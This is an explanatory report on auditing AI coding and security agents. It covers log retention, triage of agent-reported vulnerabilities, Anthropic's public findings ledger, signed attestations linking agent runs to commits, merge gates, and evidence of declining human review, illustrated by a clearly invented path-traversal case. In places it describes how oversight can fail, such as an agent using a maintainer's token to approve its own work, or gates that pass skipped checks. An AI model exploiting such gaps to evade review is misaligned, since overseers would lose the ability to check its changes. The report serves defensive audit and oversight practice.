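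Destroying the encryption key has the same effect as deleting the text if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master key. This lets a company show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But the company can recompute a deleted event key from the batch key, and a deleted batch key from the master key. An independent random key for each event would be safer for data that the company may have to erase. Whether a digest that remains after the key is destroyed counts as personal data depends on the applicable law and on what else could link it to a person.

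### Keeping, losing and holding records

A witness can reveal that a log is missing but can't restore it. The company needs a second copy of each log in another account with different administrators, so that one wrong command or stolen password can't destroy both. It should periodically restore a few logs and check their digests. After the July attack on Hugging Face, responders could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, according to Kuan.

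Zhao recommends reporting a lost log separately from a broken rule. If the approval log for one hour disappears during a move to new storage, the auditor can't tell whether a change made in that hour was approved. The company has failed to keep its records, but the auditor has no evidence that anybody skipped the approval.

For as long as the company keeps the run logs, it also has to keep whatever an auditor needs to check them. That includes the public keys and their dates of use, the timestamps, and a description of how the software wrote each record before computing its digest. The witness has to keep its numbers just as long.

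The model's provider holds some of the evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and each was identical to the copy in their second log. Such copies are valuable because the audited company can't change them, but they cover only what passed between the harness and the model, and the provider may delete them long before the audit. A company that has its provider delete everything immediately for privacy can't make this check. Other companies should save the identifier of every call and find out how long the copies remain available.

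A legal hold suspends normal deletion. If the company expects a lawsuit or an investigation over the invented flaw F-204, its lawyers can order it to preserve everything relevant, including the log of R-3118, the manifest C-57 and the keys that decrypt them. The software that deletes old logs must check for holds first, and the company must ask the provider to keep its copies. The company should record who ordered the hold, what it covered and when it ended. If the held logs contain personal data that the company would otherwise have to erase, its lawyers need to resolve the conflict before the deletion date.

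### A record of access and export

A custody record lists everyone who stored, read, copied or deleted a log. The invented custody record for R-3118 uses the simplified four-record log.

| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January, 14:12 | Logging service | Stored the log | 4 records, e6b4 |
| 15 January, 14:13 | Witness | Received the length and latest digest | 4 records, e6b4 |
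| 3 June, 09:40 | Developer | Read the log to investigate a failed download | No change |
| 16 February, 15:05 | Compliance manager | Exported the full log for the auditor | 4 records, e6b4 |
| 16 February, 15:40 | Auditor | Recomputed the chain and asked the witness for its numbers | Both match |

The entry for an export should list any filters applied, because an accurate copy could still mislead the auditor if, for example, it contained only successful tool calls. If the company removes personal data from the copy, it should keep the original and list the removals so that the auditor can ask to see a disputed passage under supervision.

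The entries should come from the storage system's access log, because employees who want to hide their access can leave themselves off a form. Administrators can often read or copy files without using the normal export function, so the log has to record that access too. The access log needs the same protection as the run logs and must be kept in a store that those administrators can't change.

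## Recording a finding from intake to acceptance

Most of the flaws that agents report never lead to a patch. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain's software, runs agents against its own protocol code. In *The triage is the product*, Baxevanis (2026) writes for the Foundation's security team that most candidates are wrong, duplicate or out of scope. An auditor who sees only accepted reports can't tell whether the project had good reasons to reject the rest. The record therefore has to start when a report arrives, before anybody knows whether the flaw is real.

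### The intake record

The invented company gives every report a number when it arrives. The Foundation uses the word "finding" only for a report with a working reproducer, so its count of findings would be lower than the company's for the same reports. The advantage of numbering every report is that a deleted one leaves a gap in the sequence.

In the invented case, F-204 came from a scanning agent. The table uses CVSS, a common system that scores the severity of flaws from 0 to 10.

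| Field | Invented entry for F-204 |
|---|---|
| Intake | 13 January, 22:58 UTC |
| Source and run | Scanning agent, run R-3102, configuration C-49 |
| Commit scanned | 4b7e, the commit behind release 4.2.0 |
| Claim | A file name beginning with "../" makes the download handler return files from outside its folder |
| Claimed severity | High, 7.5 under CVSS 3.1; the agent assumed that no login is needed |
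| Reproducer | Test script, digest 9ac2 |
| Reproducer's result | 14 January, 09:50; a maintainer ran it on a fresh copy of 4b7e and got the file |
| Duplicate check | 14 January, 10:05; compared with all open, fixed and rejected findings; closest match F-131, in the upload handler |
| Decision | Accepted by the security lead, 14 January, 10:30; an ordinary user can read the server's password file |
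| Final severity | Medium, 6.5 under CVSS 3.1; the attacker needs an account |
| State | Accepted; repair assigned to run R-3118 |

The commit is needed because "the current version" will refer to different code by the time of the audit. The digest of the reproducer lets an auditor confirm that the company later tested the fix with the same script, not a weaker one.

The Foundation's agents attach a key to each candidate so that two agents don't pursue the same flaw. A key made from the entry point, the place in the code and the type of flaw is more stable than one made from the title, because two agents can describe the same flaw in different words. A company that reports flaws to other projects should also repeat the duplicate check just before it sends the report. Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's public list of findings that had been patched before Anthropic reported them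 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

### The reproducer rule

At the Foundation, a candidate becomes a finding only when a self-contained program reproduces the failure against the real code and runs for someone who didn't write it. Baxevanis considers this the team's most important rule, mainly because it removes false positives, three kinds of which recur.

A crash may happen only in a debug build, the version programmers use for testing. In the version users install, the number that caused the crash wraps around and the program keeps running.

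A reproducer may also construct an internal value by hand that no real input could produce, because earlier checks would reject any such input. The invented F-204 could easily have had this problem. Some web servers resolve "../" in an address before the application sees it, so a test that calls the handler directly could succeed where no real request would. The company's reproducer therefore sends an ordinary request to the complete application.

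The last kind comes from formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check code. The proof is correct, but the statement it proves is true whatever the code does, or is weaker than the property that mattered. Ordinary tests can have the same flaw. If the reproducer for F-204 checked only that the server answered without an error, a harmless "file not found" page might pass. The reproducer instead puts a file with random text outside the download folder and looks for that text in the response.

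Once a flaw has a working reproducer, the Foundation still has to judge how much the flaw matters. It checks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration, and compares the attacker's cost with the damage to the network. A person then makes the final decision. With each artifact, the team records what produced it, with what context and against which revision, so that somebody can rerun it months later.

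Requiring a reproducer can also exclude real flaws. Baxevanis finds that agents do poorly on flaws that arise when individually valid steps happen in the wrong order. For these flaws, the agents only suggest sequences, and a separate test program runs them. If the company's attempts to build a reproducer all fail, that doesn't show the code is safe.

### People and agents in triage

Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes the system at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Several agents assess each suspected flaw, and another classifies it as confirmed, disproven or rejected. A human consultant then reproduces the exploit for every confirmed finding and checks that no overlooked control blocks it. Mandiant discards findings that fail these checks.

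For an audit, a company should close the findings it rejects rather than delete them. The consultants' check catches only false alarms that the agents confirmed, not real flaws that they wrongly dismissed. Those flaws can be found only if the company keeps the dismissed findings and the agents' reasons for dismissing them.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot, Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one in twenty became a report. That ratio alone doesn't measure the scanner's quality, because a raw finding can drop out if it is false, repeats another, is trivial or nobody had time for it. An auditor would need the number dropped for each reason.

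Other companies use agents for the triage itself. Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 reports through its bug bounty program in the first half of 2026. It built a triage agent that agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. At that rate, the agent would disagree with an engineer on about 200 of the 1,390. Agreement could be lower on new reports, because Elastic tuned the agent's rules on its full collection of reports, which probably included the 764. A record of a triage decision should therefore identify whether an agent or a person made it, and which configuration the agent used.

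Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service, sends findings that no human has reviewed to open-source maintainers who opt in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The maintainers do the triage, so their own intake record may be the only evidence that a person examined a finding.

### Closing a rejected finding

"Rejected" is too vague for an audit, because a false claim and a real flaw that nobody wants to fix need different evidence.

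| Closing state | Meaning | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Somebody showed that the claim is false | The evidence, such as the check that blocks the request |
| Not reproduced | Nobody could trigger the failure | Each attempt, with the commit and environment |
| Duplicate | Another finding covers the same flaw | That finding's identifier and both dates |
| Out of scope | The behaviour is real, but the project doesn't promise to prevent it | The version of the security policy then in force |
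| Won't fix | The flaw is real and somebody accepted the risk | Who accepted it, why, and when to look again |

The record should also show who closed each finding and when. Rejections have lasting effects because projects compare new reports with old ones. Baxevanis explains that without a list of known, fixed and rejected issues, agents keep rediscovering closed issues. But one wrong rejection on such a list can suppress every later, correct report of the same flaw. A company should reopen a rejected finding when the code or the assumption behind the rejection changes.

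### Anthropic's public ledger

Few organisations publish any of these records. Anthropic does so for part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and for those scans it publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with one entry per finding (Anthropic, 2026).

Before Anthropic reveals a flaw, it publishes in the ledger the SHA-3-512 digest of a document in a fixed format. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that document includes the project, target commit, description, steps to reproduce the flaw, severity ratings and the digest of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Until the maintainer has been notified, outsiders see only the document's digest and a date. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document and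 anyone can recompute its digest. If an outside firm has revised its severity rating in the meantime, the page shows both the original and the new rating.

A matching digest proves that the document hasn't changed since Anthropic committed to it. The commitment date is weaker evidence because Anthropic warns that "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the digest. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also complains that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. To date the commitment, an auditor should rely on the earliest copy of the ledger that lists the digest and was saved by an outsider.

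Some entries will never be testable, because if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the digest stays in the ledger but the document remains secret. Most candidates aren't in the ledger.

### The figures for 2 November

The table recomputes the shares from Anthropic's dashboard and from the breakdown of the ledger that Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports from VulnCheck's analysis.

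| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% of candidates |
| Duplicates | 1,654 | 22.5% of ledger |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% of ledger |
| Remaining entries | 5,276 | 71.8% of ledger |
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 92.2% of remaining |
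| Not yet reported | 193 | 3.7% of remaining |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 4.1% of remaining |

Infosecurity Magazine gives the 4,866 as "almost 13%" of the 5,276, but they are almost 13% of all candidates. It also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all candidates, but the correct figure is 0.57%. More seriously, it describes the 5,276 as validated, when they are only what is left after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, and it warns on its dashboard that these may include false positives.

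Anthropic attributes the gap between candidates and reports to a shortage of people. It calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step", and in October it said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". Its main evidence is that there were 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates grew by almost 12,000. But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so it is fairer to compare fixes with reported findings than with candidates. The dashboard also lists more fixes than the ledger, with 629 patched findings (12.4% of the 5,087 reported), 208 more than in September.

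Garrity had already noticed in September that the two counts disagreed. The ledger may be slower to mark fixes, but Anthropic should explain the difference. The figure of 629 is itself uncertain, since Anthropic wrote in a report quoted by SecurityWeek that it was probably undercounting patches. Some maintainers fix flaws without an advisory, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search for the patches. The definition also varies slightly, as the dashboard counts fixes that maintainers have "created and released", while the glossary requires only that a patch has "landed". In the invented case, F-204 would meet the glossary's definition when pull request 881 merged, but would not meet the dashboard's until release 4.2.1.

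The glossary defines a "duplicate" as an entry that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. An entry that repeats a publicly known issue counts as withdrawn. This contradicts VulnCheck, which takes the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits. Anthropic says its totals of reported findings fell between October and November because many turned out to be duplicates of each other, so maintainers had already received several reports of the same flaw. That is arguably a better criticism than VulnCheck's, since checking for duplicates before sending would have saved maintainers the work.

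### What a true-positive rate leaves out

The 94.2% rate covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms reviewed. If half of the other 31,590 were real, the rate for all candidates would be 57%. Calculating the true rate from the reviewed candidates requires knowing how Anthropic chose them. In May, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900, or 90.8%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the software company Echo, which later compiled these figures, warned that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample. The firms may have received the most convincing candidates first.

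Press reports can also misstate how many projects were scanned. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Help Net Security writes that Anthropic pointed its model at 281 projects, but 281 is the number of projects with disclosed flaws in the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

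The rise to 94.2% doesn't show that the newer candidates were better. On 26 August, the dashboard listed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 confirmed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November, reviewed findings had increased by 1,368 and confirmed findings by 1,433. Confirmations can increase by more than reviews only if Anthropic also changed the count of older findings, for example by adding late verdicts, reversing rejections or removing findings. An auditor would ask for a list of these changes.

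The definition of "true" matters as much as the denominator. Anthropic counts real bugs as true even if somebody had already reported them or maintainers won't fix them. VulnCheck is therefore wrong to expect duplicates to lower the rate, but right that the rate doesn't measure how many new, useful findings maintainers get. In a test of an early OSS Scanner, penetration testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. The scanner was right 99% of the time if duplicates count as true, and 88% if they don't.

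Results also depend on the code under examination. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from the scanner when VulnCheck wrote about them. They decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. This 24% confirmation rate doesn't refute Anthropic's 94.2%, because no outside firm had reviewed the curl reports and curl is a single project. But it means a maintainer shouldn't expect Anthropic's rate to hold for their own code. Baxevanis declines to publish acceptance rates for much the same reason.

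### Two severity ratings

Anthropic publishes a comparison of Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. The ratings are identical for 88.0% of the findings, but the firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%). Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower.

Maintainers disagree with the model more. Garrity found that, among findings with both ratings in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security examined an earlier group of 27 published flaws. Claude's Mythos model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating. In one downgraded case, the model described an attacker who could control workflows across the Temporal Server program. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, or low, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.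 A model can easily miss such conditions if it has only the source code.

Selection also affects these comparisons. In the November comparison, the firms rated as high or critical 96% of the findings that Claude had rated that way. In May, the share was 62.4% of 1,752 findings, according to The Indian Express. The May figure includes findings that turned out to be invalid. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and many downgraded findings probably never entered the ledger because Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones. The model may also have improved, but these two figures aren't enough to show that.

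The company has to keep both ratings because each explains different decisions. The model's rating may have determined which findings people examined first, while the final rating determines how quickly they have to fix the flaw. If the final rating overwrites the model's, an auditor can't see whether a serious flaw waited for months while people examined flaws the model had overrated.

The reason for a change also belongs in the record. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* criticises the ledger for omitting the CVSS metrics, the individual judgments behind a score. In the invented F-204, the score changed because of a single metric. The scanning agent entered "none" for the privileges an attacker needs, and the security lead changed it to "low" because the download page requires an account. An auditor can check the lead's reason by trying to download a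 file without logging in.

### Claims without a ledger

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, claims far more confirmed flaws than Anthropic but has published much less evidence. Its NOVA system read the code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*. NOVA's own pipeline confirmed each one. Unit 42 has not named any affected project, published a CVE identifier (a number in the public catalogue of known flaws) or said when it reported any of the flaws to maintainers.

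NOVA's total of 5,421 findings is also hard to interpret because it combines 1,280 flaws in software packages with 4,141 dependent programs whose code reaches such a flaw. Counting both makes sense for users, who need to know whether their program is exposed, but repairing one package may close many findings at once. Severity also depends on the scoring system. More than a quarter of the findings are high or critical under CVSS 3.1 and almost two fifths under CVSS 4.0, so a rating is ambiguous without its CVSS version.

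Anthropic made a similar claim outside its ledger in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company announced that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, a figure based on a survey of some partners. An auditor can't trace that total to individual findings.

Unit 42 has good reason not to name projects with unfixed flaws, since attackers could use the information. But it could publish a cryptographic digest of each finding now and the details after the fix. Outsiders could then check whether the flaws it later reveals were on the original list, and count how many of the 14,090 it never reveals.

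## Linking the agent's patch to its review and merge

In the invented case, the log of run R-3118 contains the ID of the commit that the run produced, 8d1f. An auditor who samples merged changes starts from the commit, so the company also needs a link from the commit to the run.

### Four ways to mark an agent's commit

A trailer is a line in a fixed format at the end of a commit message. Many coding agents add a `Co-authored-by` trailer with the product's name. Anyone who has the code can read this trailer, but it can be wrong or missing because it is free text. It also identifies the product rather than the run. A company can add its own trailer to identify the run, such as `Agent-Run: R-3118`.

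A bot account is an account that only agents use. The author name in a commit is free text, like a trailer, so a bot's name there is equally weak evidence. The hosting platform's record of which account pushed the commit is much stronger evidence, because the platform checked that account's credentials. In the invented case, the platform recorded that repair-agent pushed 8d1f. This method fails when developers run agents on their own machines and push the results under their own names.

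Line-level formats record who or what wrote each line, which helps when a person and an agent edit the same file. They are less useful for deletions, because if an agent removes a security check, no line remains to label. One such format, Agent Trace, was at version 0.1.0 in January 2026 and was still a request for comments.

A signed attestation is a separate document that identifies the commit and the run logs by their digests. Adding one doesn't require editing the commit, and any later change to the commit or a log is detectable.

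| Method | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Usually the product; the run, if the company adds its identifier | Anyone who writes the commit can invent or omit it |
| Bot account | The account that pushed the commit | No trace of agents that work under a developer's account |
| Line-level format | The origin of each remaining line | Deleted lines, and lines that later edits move or rewrite |
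| Signed attestation | The commit and the exact logs behind it | Useful only if someone creates it and keeps the logs |

For an agent's security patch, a company should use the attestation as its main evidence and add a trailer so people notice the link. The push record provides a check that doesn't depend on either.

### Agents in published security fixes

Outsiders who study agents' work on public code mostly have to rely on trailers. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, collected the 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. They searched the histories of 7,643 related code repositories for commits that met at least one of four rules:

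- The message credits an agent, for example in a co-author trailer or a phrase such as "generated by GitHub Copilot".
- The author or committer name exactly matches a known bot account.
- The commit adds an instruction file for agents, such as AGENTS.md.
- The commit adds configuration files for an agent.

They then looked for these commits among the ones that advisories cite, usually as the fix. Both the full commit identifier and the repository had to match. This produced 498 advisories, and two of the researchers checked the evidence for each by hand. They rejected 29 because the commits attributed to the agent Devin came from one of two human contributors with that first name.

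Of the remaining 469 advisories, 448 cite a commit that credits an agent directly. For the other 21, the only sign of an agent is that the cited commit also added instruction or configuration files. The rule on messages matches 447 advisories and the rule on bot names matches four, so almost all the direct evidence is free text. Path traversal, the flaw in the invented F-204, accounts for 10.7% of the 469, compared with 7.4% of other advisories from the same months.

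Segal and colleagues keep the 21 separate because an AGENTS.md file shows only that maintainers prepared their project for agents, and a person may still have written the patch. For the same reason, they don't count a fix merely because its repository already contained such a file. An auditor should be equally careful with a company's licences for a coding agent, which make it more likely that an agent wrote a given patch, but only a record of that patch can establish it.

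Even direct credit doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote or whether a person rewrote it, and the cited commit may be a test or a copy of the fix for an older version. The count also misses agents that left no trace. The 469 are therefore a count of visible credit, not an estimate of how many security fixes agents wrote. The share of reviewed advisories with visible credit rose from 1.0% in 2025 to between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September 2026.

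Segal and colleagues propose adding a structured field to advisories for recording which tasks an agent performed on a fix (generating, reviewing, testing or documenting it) and the name of the person who accepted it.

### A signed statement for the patch

The attestation that Kainan and Hershman propose builds on in-toto, an open framework for checking that software went through the expected steps before reaching users. An in-toto statement has one or more subjects (the items it is about), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claims themselves). A standard envelope called DSSE holds the statement and its signature.

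A company can already use in-toto to state that a named step produced a named file. Kainan and Hershman add a predicate for the agent sessions that affected a commit. The table applies the predicate's main fields to pull request 881, an invented example in which the maintainer added a second commit, a2c9, by hand.

| Field | Meaning | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The outcome, with its address and digest | Commit a2c9 |
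| Cited logs | The address and digest of each session's log | R-3118, digest 40ac |
| Owner | The person accountable for the work | The maintainer who started R-3118 |
| Reviewers | People who oversaw the work (optional) | None |
| Result | How the process ended | COMPLETED |

The statement can also list the models, tools, policy documents, task and starting commit. It has no field for the lines a person wrote, so an auditor would have to compare 8d1f with a2c9 to separate the agent's work from the maintainer's.

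The value "COMPLETED" means that the commit is ready for review, not that anyone has approved it. The reviewers field lists only names, not when each person reviewed the commit, what they decided or which version they read. In the example of a developer working alongside an agent, ada@myorg.com is both the owner and the only reviewer. A rule that only requires a reviewer would accept this, so the rule must also require that the reviewer is not the owner. In the example of an agent working alone, the statement names no reviewer, so either rule would block the change.

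Because every statement identifies its logs, the company can also trace the links back from logs to commits. If a tool turns out to be malicious, the company can search for all logs that mention it, then find the statements that cite those logs and the commits those statements describe. Kainan and Hershman point out that this requires a search index as well as storage.

### The check at merge

A statement prevents nothing unless somebody checks it. Kainan and Hershman propose an automatic gate that runs outside the agent's reach before a merge or a deployment. It works as follows:

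1. The gate gets the commit's identifier from the hosting platform and fetches the statement about that commit.
2. It checks that an authorised signer signed the statement and that the predicate type is the expected one.
3. It compares the statement's subject with the identifier from the platform.
4. It fetches every cited log and recomputes its digest.
5. It applies the company's rules to the fields, for example that the model is on an approved list.

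If the statement is missing or any check fails, the gate blocks the change. The gate doesn't repeat the run, and it can't detect a session that nobody logged. The rules also need protection, since anyone who can edit them can let any change through. The company should keep each version of the rules and record which one the gate applied.

A GitHub project can require certain checks to pass before a merge, but Kainan and Hershman warn that GitHub also accepts a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral". If the gate skips its work when it finds no statement, the changes with the worst records will pass, so the gate must report a failure when the statement is missing. On GitLab, the gate must be part of the pipeline that the "Pipelines must succeed" setting refers to, or its result won't stop the merge.

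An auditor should therefore ask for the outcome of each required check rather than a single overall pass. Suppose the company runs the reproducer for F-204 only when the download folder's code changes, and a patch fixes the flaw by changing a shared library instead. The platform would skip the reproducer and still allow the merge.

### What SLSA adds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading how well a project protects its software from tampering. It uses in-toto statements to record how a build service made a program. Since version 1.2 it has had separate levels for builds and for source code.

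| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build took place exists | The project uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | The project preserves its history and has a record for each revision |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and protects the signing key | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules |
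| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

For the invented patch, a build record would link release 4.2.1 to the merged commit. The source records would show which rules protected the main code when somebody merged pull request 881. No SLSA level requires a link to run R-3118, so SLSA complements the statement about the agent's sessions but can't replace it.

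Source level 4 requires two people to agree to a change. If an agent writes a patch that no person takes responsibility for, and one person approves it, only one person has agreed. A company that wants this level should have a named person submit the agent's work and another approve it.

### The reviewer's decision

The approval needs its own record because the statement about the agent's work may exist before anyone reviews the patch. In the invented case, the maintainer who started R-3118 opens pull request 881 at 14:20 on 15 January. A second maintainer reads 8d1f that afternoon and finds a mistake. The new check only tests whether the file's location begins with the name of the download folder, so a request could still reach a neighbouring folder called "downloads-old". The first maintainer corrects this by hand in a2c9, and the second maintainer approves that commit the next morning.

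| Field | Invented entry for pull request 881 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Second maintainer, through a personal account that agents can't use |
| Authority | Listed owner of the download code; did not start R-3118 or write either commit |
| Version reviewed | Commit a2c9, compared with main at 5f31 |
| Evidence seen | Full difference between the two versions, log of R-3118, test results for a2c9 |
| Time | 16 January, 10:15 UTC |
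| Verdict | Approved; changes requested on 8d1f on 15 January, 16:05 |
| Reasons | 8d1f let requests into folders with similar names; a2c9 compares complete folder names |
| Overrides | None |
| Merge | 16 January, 10:22, by the second maintainer; all required checks ran and passed; resulting commit e90d |

The platform can supply the reviewer's identity, the time, the verdict and the version reviewed. It normally doesn't record which evidence the reviewer read or why they had authority, so the company has to add both. The record must show the reviewer's authority as it stood on the day of the review, because the list of code owners may have changed by the time of the audit.

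*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most of them initially trusted AI pull requests less than human ones. Respondents said they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent when reviewing AI pull requests, but verified both kinds in much the same way. Although these are self-reports rather than observations of actual reviews, they suggest that a pull request should name the person who prompted the agent, since reviewers consider that person's expertise.

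An override is a decision to merge despite a missing approval or a failed check. Urgent security fixes sometimes need one. The record should name the person who allowed it, the rule they set aside, the reason and the deadline for a later review. Without this record, an auditor can't tell whether the rule was set aside because of an emergency or out of habit.

### Approvals that don't cover the merged change

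If the second maintainer had approved 8d1f and the first had then pushed a2c9, the approval would not cover the code that entered the product. Platforms can cancel approvals after a new push, but a project has to switch this on. The auditor should compare the commit recorded in the approval with the last commit before the merge. Comparing timestamps is not enough, because a reviewer may open the page, miss a push that arrives ten minutes later and then approve the older version.

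Platforms commonly prevent authors from approving their own pull requests, but this can fail to separate duties when an agent writes the patch. If the account repair-agent had opened pull request 881, the platform might have treated the agent as the author and accepted an approval from the maintainer who started the run. That maintainer chose the task, approved the push and may be inclined to defend the result. The company's rule should therefore prevent anyone who started or directed a run behind the change, or wrote part of it, from approving it. The gate can apply this rule only if the run log identifies who started or directed each run.

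The rule provides little assurance when accounts are shared, because one person may control both accounts named on a pull request, and an agent with a maintainer's access token could approve its own work. The approving account should require a login that agents can't complete, and the auditor should check who held that account's credentials when the patch was approved.

Merging can also break links that were previously correct. A squash merge combines all of a pull request's commits into one new commit, while a rebase recreates each commit on top of the latest main code. Both produce commits with new identifiers. In the invented case, squashing 8d1f and a2c9 produced e90d, which appears in neither the run log nor the approval. Trailers may disappear too, depending on how the platform writes the new commit message. Segal and colleagues advise maintainers to preserve them.

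Kainan and Hershman suggest that the statement name the commit on the main branch, because developers often rewrite earlier commits. But the gate has to check the statement before the merge, when the squashed commit doesn't yet exist. A company that squashes commits needs a statement for a2c9 before the merge and a record afterwards that links a2c9 to e90d.

An auditor can test that link. Every Git commit contains a tree identifier, a digest of all the project's files at that point. If nobody had changed the main code since the maintainer created the branch, the trees of a2c9 and e90d must be identical. If somebody had, the auditor can repeat the merge of a2c9 into the earlier main code and compare the result with e90d. A difference could come from a conflict that somebody resolved by hand, and those lines need their own approval. The company must keep a2c9 for this test, even if it deletes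 the branch.

### Whether an approval shows real review

All these records can be in order even if the reviewer clicked "approve" without reading anything. Pull request 881 has better evidence than most that someone read the patch, because the second maintainer found a specific mistake and the next commit corrected it. An approval without comments is ambiguous, since a careful reviewer may also find nothing to criticise.

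The most detailed figures come from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

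| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without a comment. The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a comment fell from about 44% to about 31%. If the company's auditor had tested only whether an approval existed, they would have missed most of this decline.

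The decline also affected code that the company hadn't labelled as AI-authored. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and allowed for size, those with the label were just as likely to get a human review as those without it. The labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. An auditor who examines only agents' patches could therefore miss that the whole company now reviews less.

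The evidence on quality is more reassuring, but weak. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. This is a serious limitation for security, because a flawed check like the one in 8d1f can go unnoticed for years. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its figures may not be typical.

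Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with visible AI use as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on those without. Part of the fall may reflect larger code changes, since regular contributors' median output of code nearly tripled. The share of pull requests without visible AI use that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%, but it fell from about 50% to below 30% for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Such accounts often use automation, so a company should count approvals separately for each account that agents use.

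Two other studies of public projects found even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did occur. People often steered an agent instead of judging the code themselves. An auditor who counts every human comment as oversight would therefore include instructions to an agent, such as "fix the failing test". *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who owned little of the code were approved faster than those from core members, though a careful project would want the opposite.

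However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Both findings can be true because an analysis of conversations leaves out pull requests that nobody discussed. Reviewers may work harder on the AI code they examine while leaving more of it unexamined.

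None of these measures can settle whether the reviewer of a particular patch understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor select a piece of work at short notice and ask those who produced it to explain its design, behaviour and possible failures without help from AI. The auditor would look for understanding they had when they approved the work, not what they have learned since. If they failed the audit, releases that depend on the work would stop until they remedied the failure. The proposal is for the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

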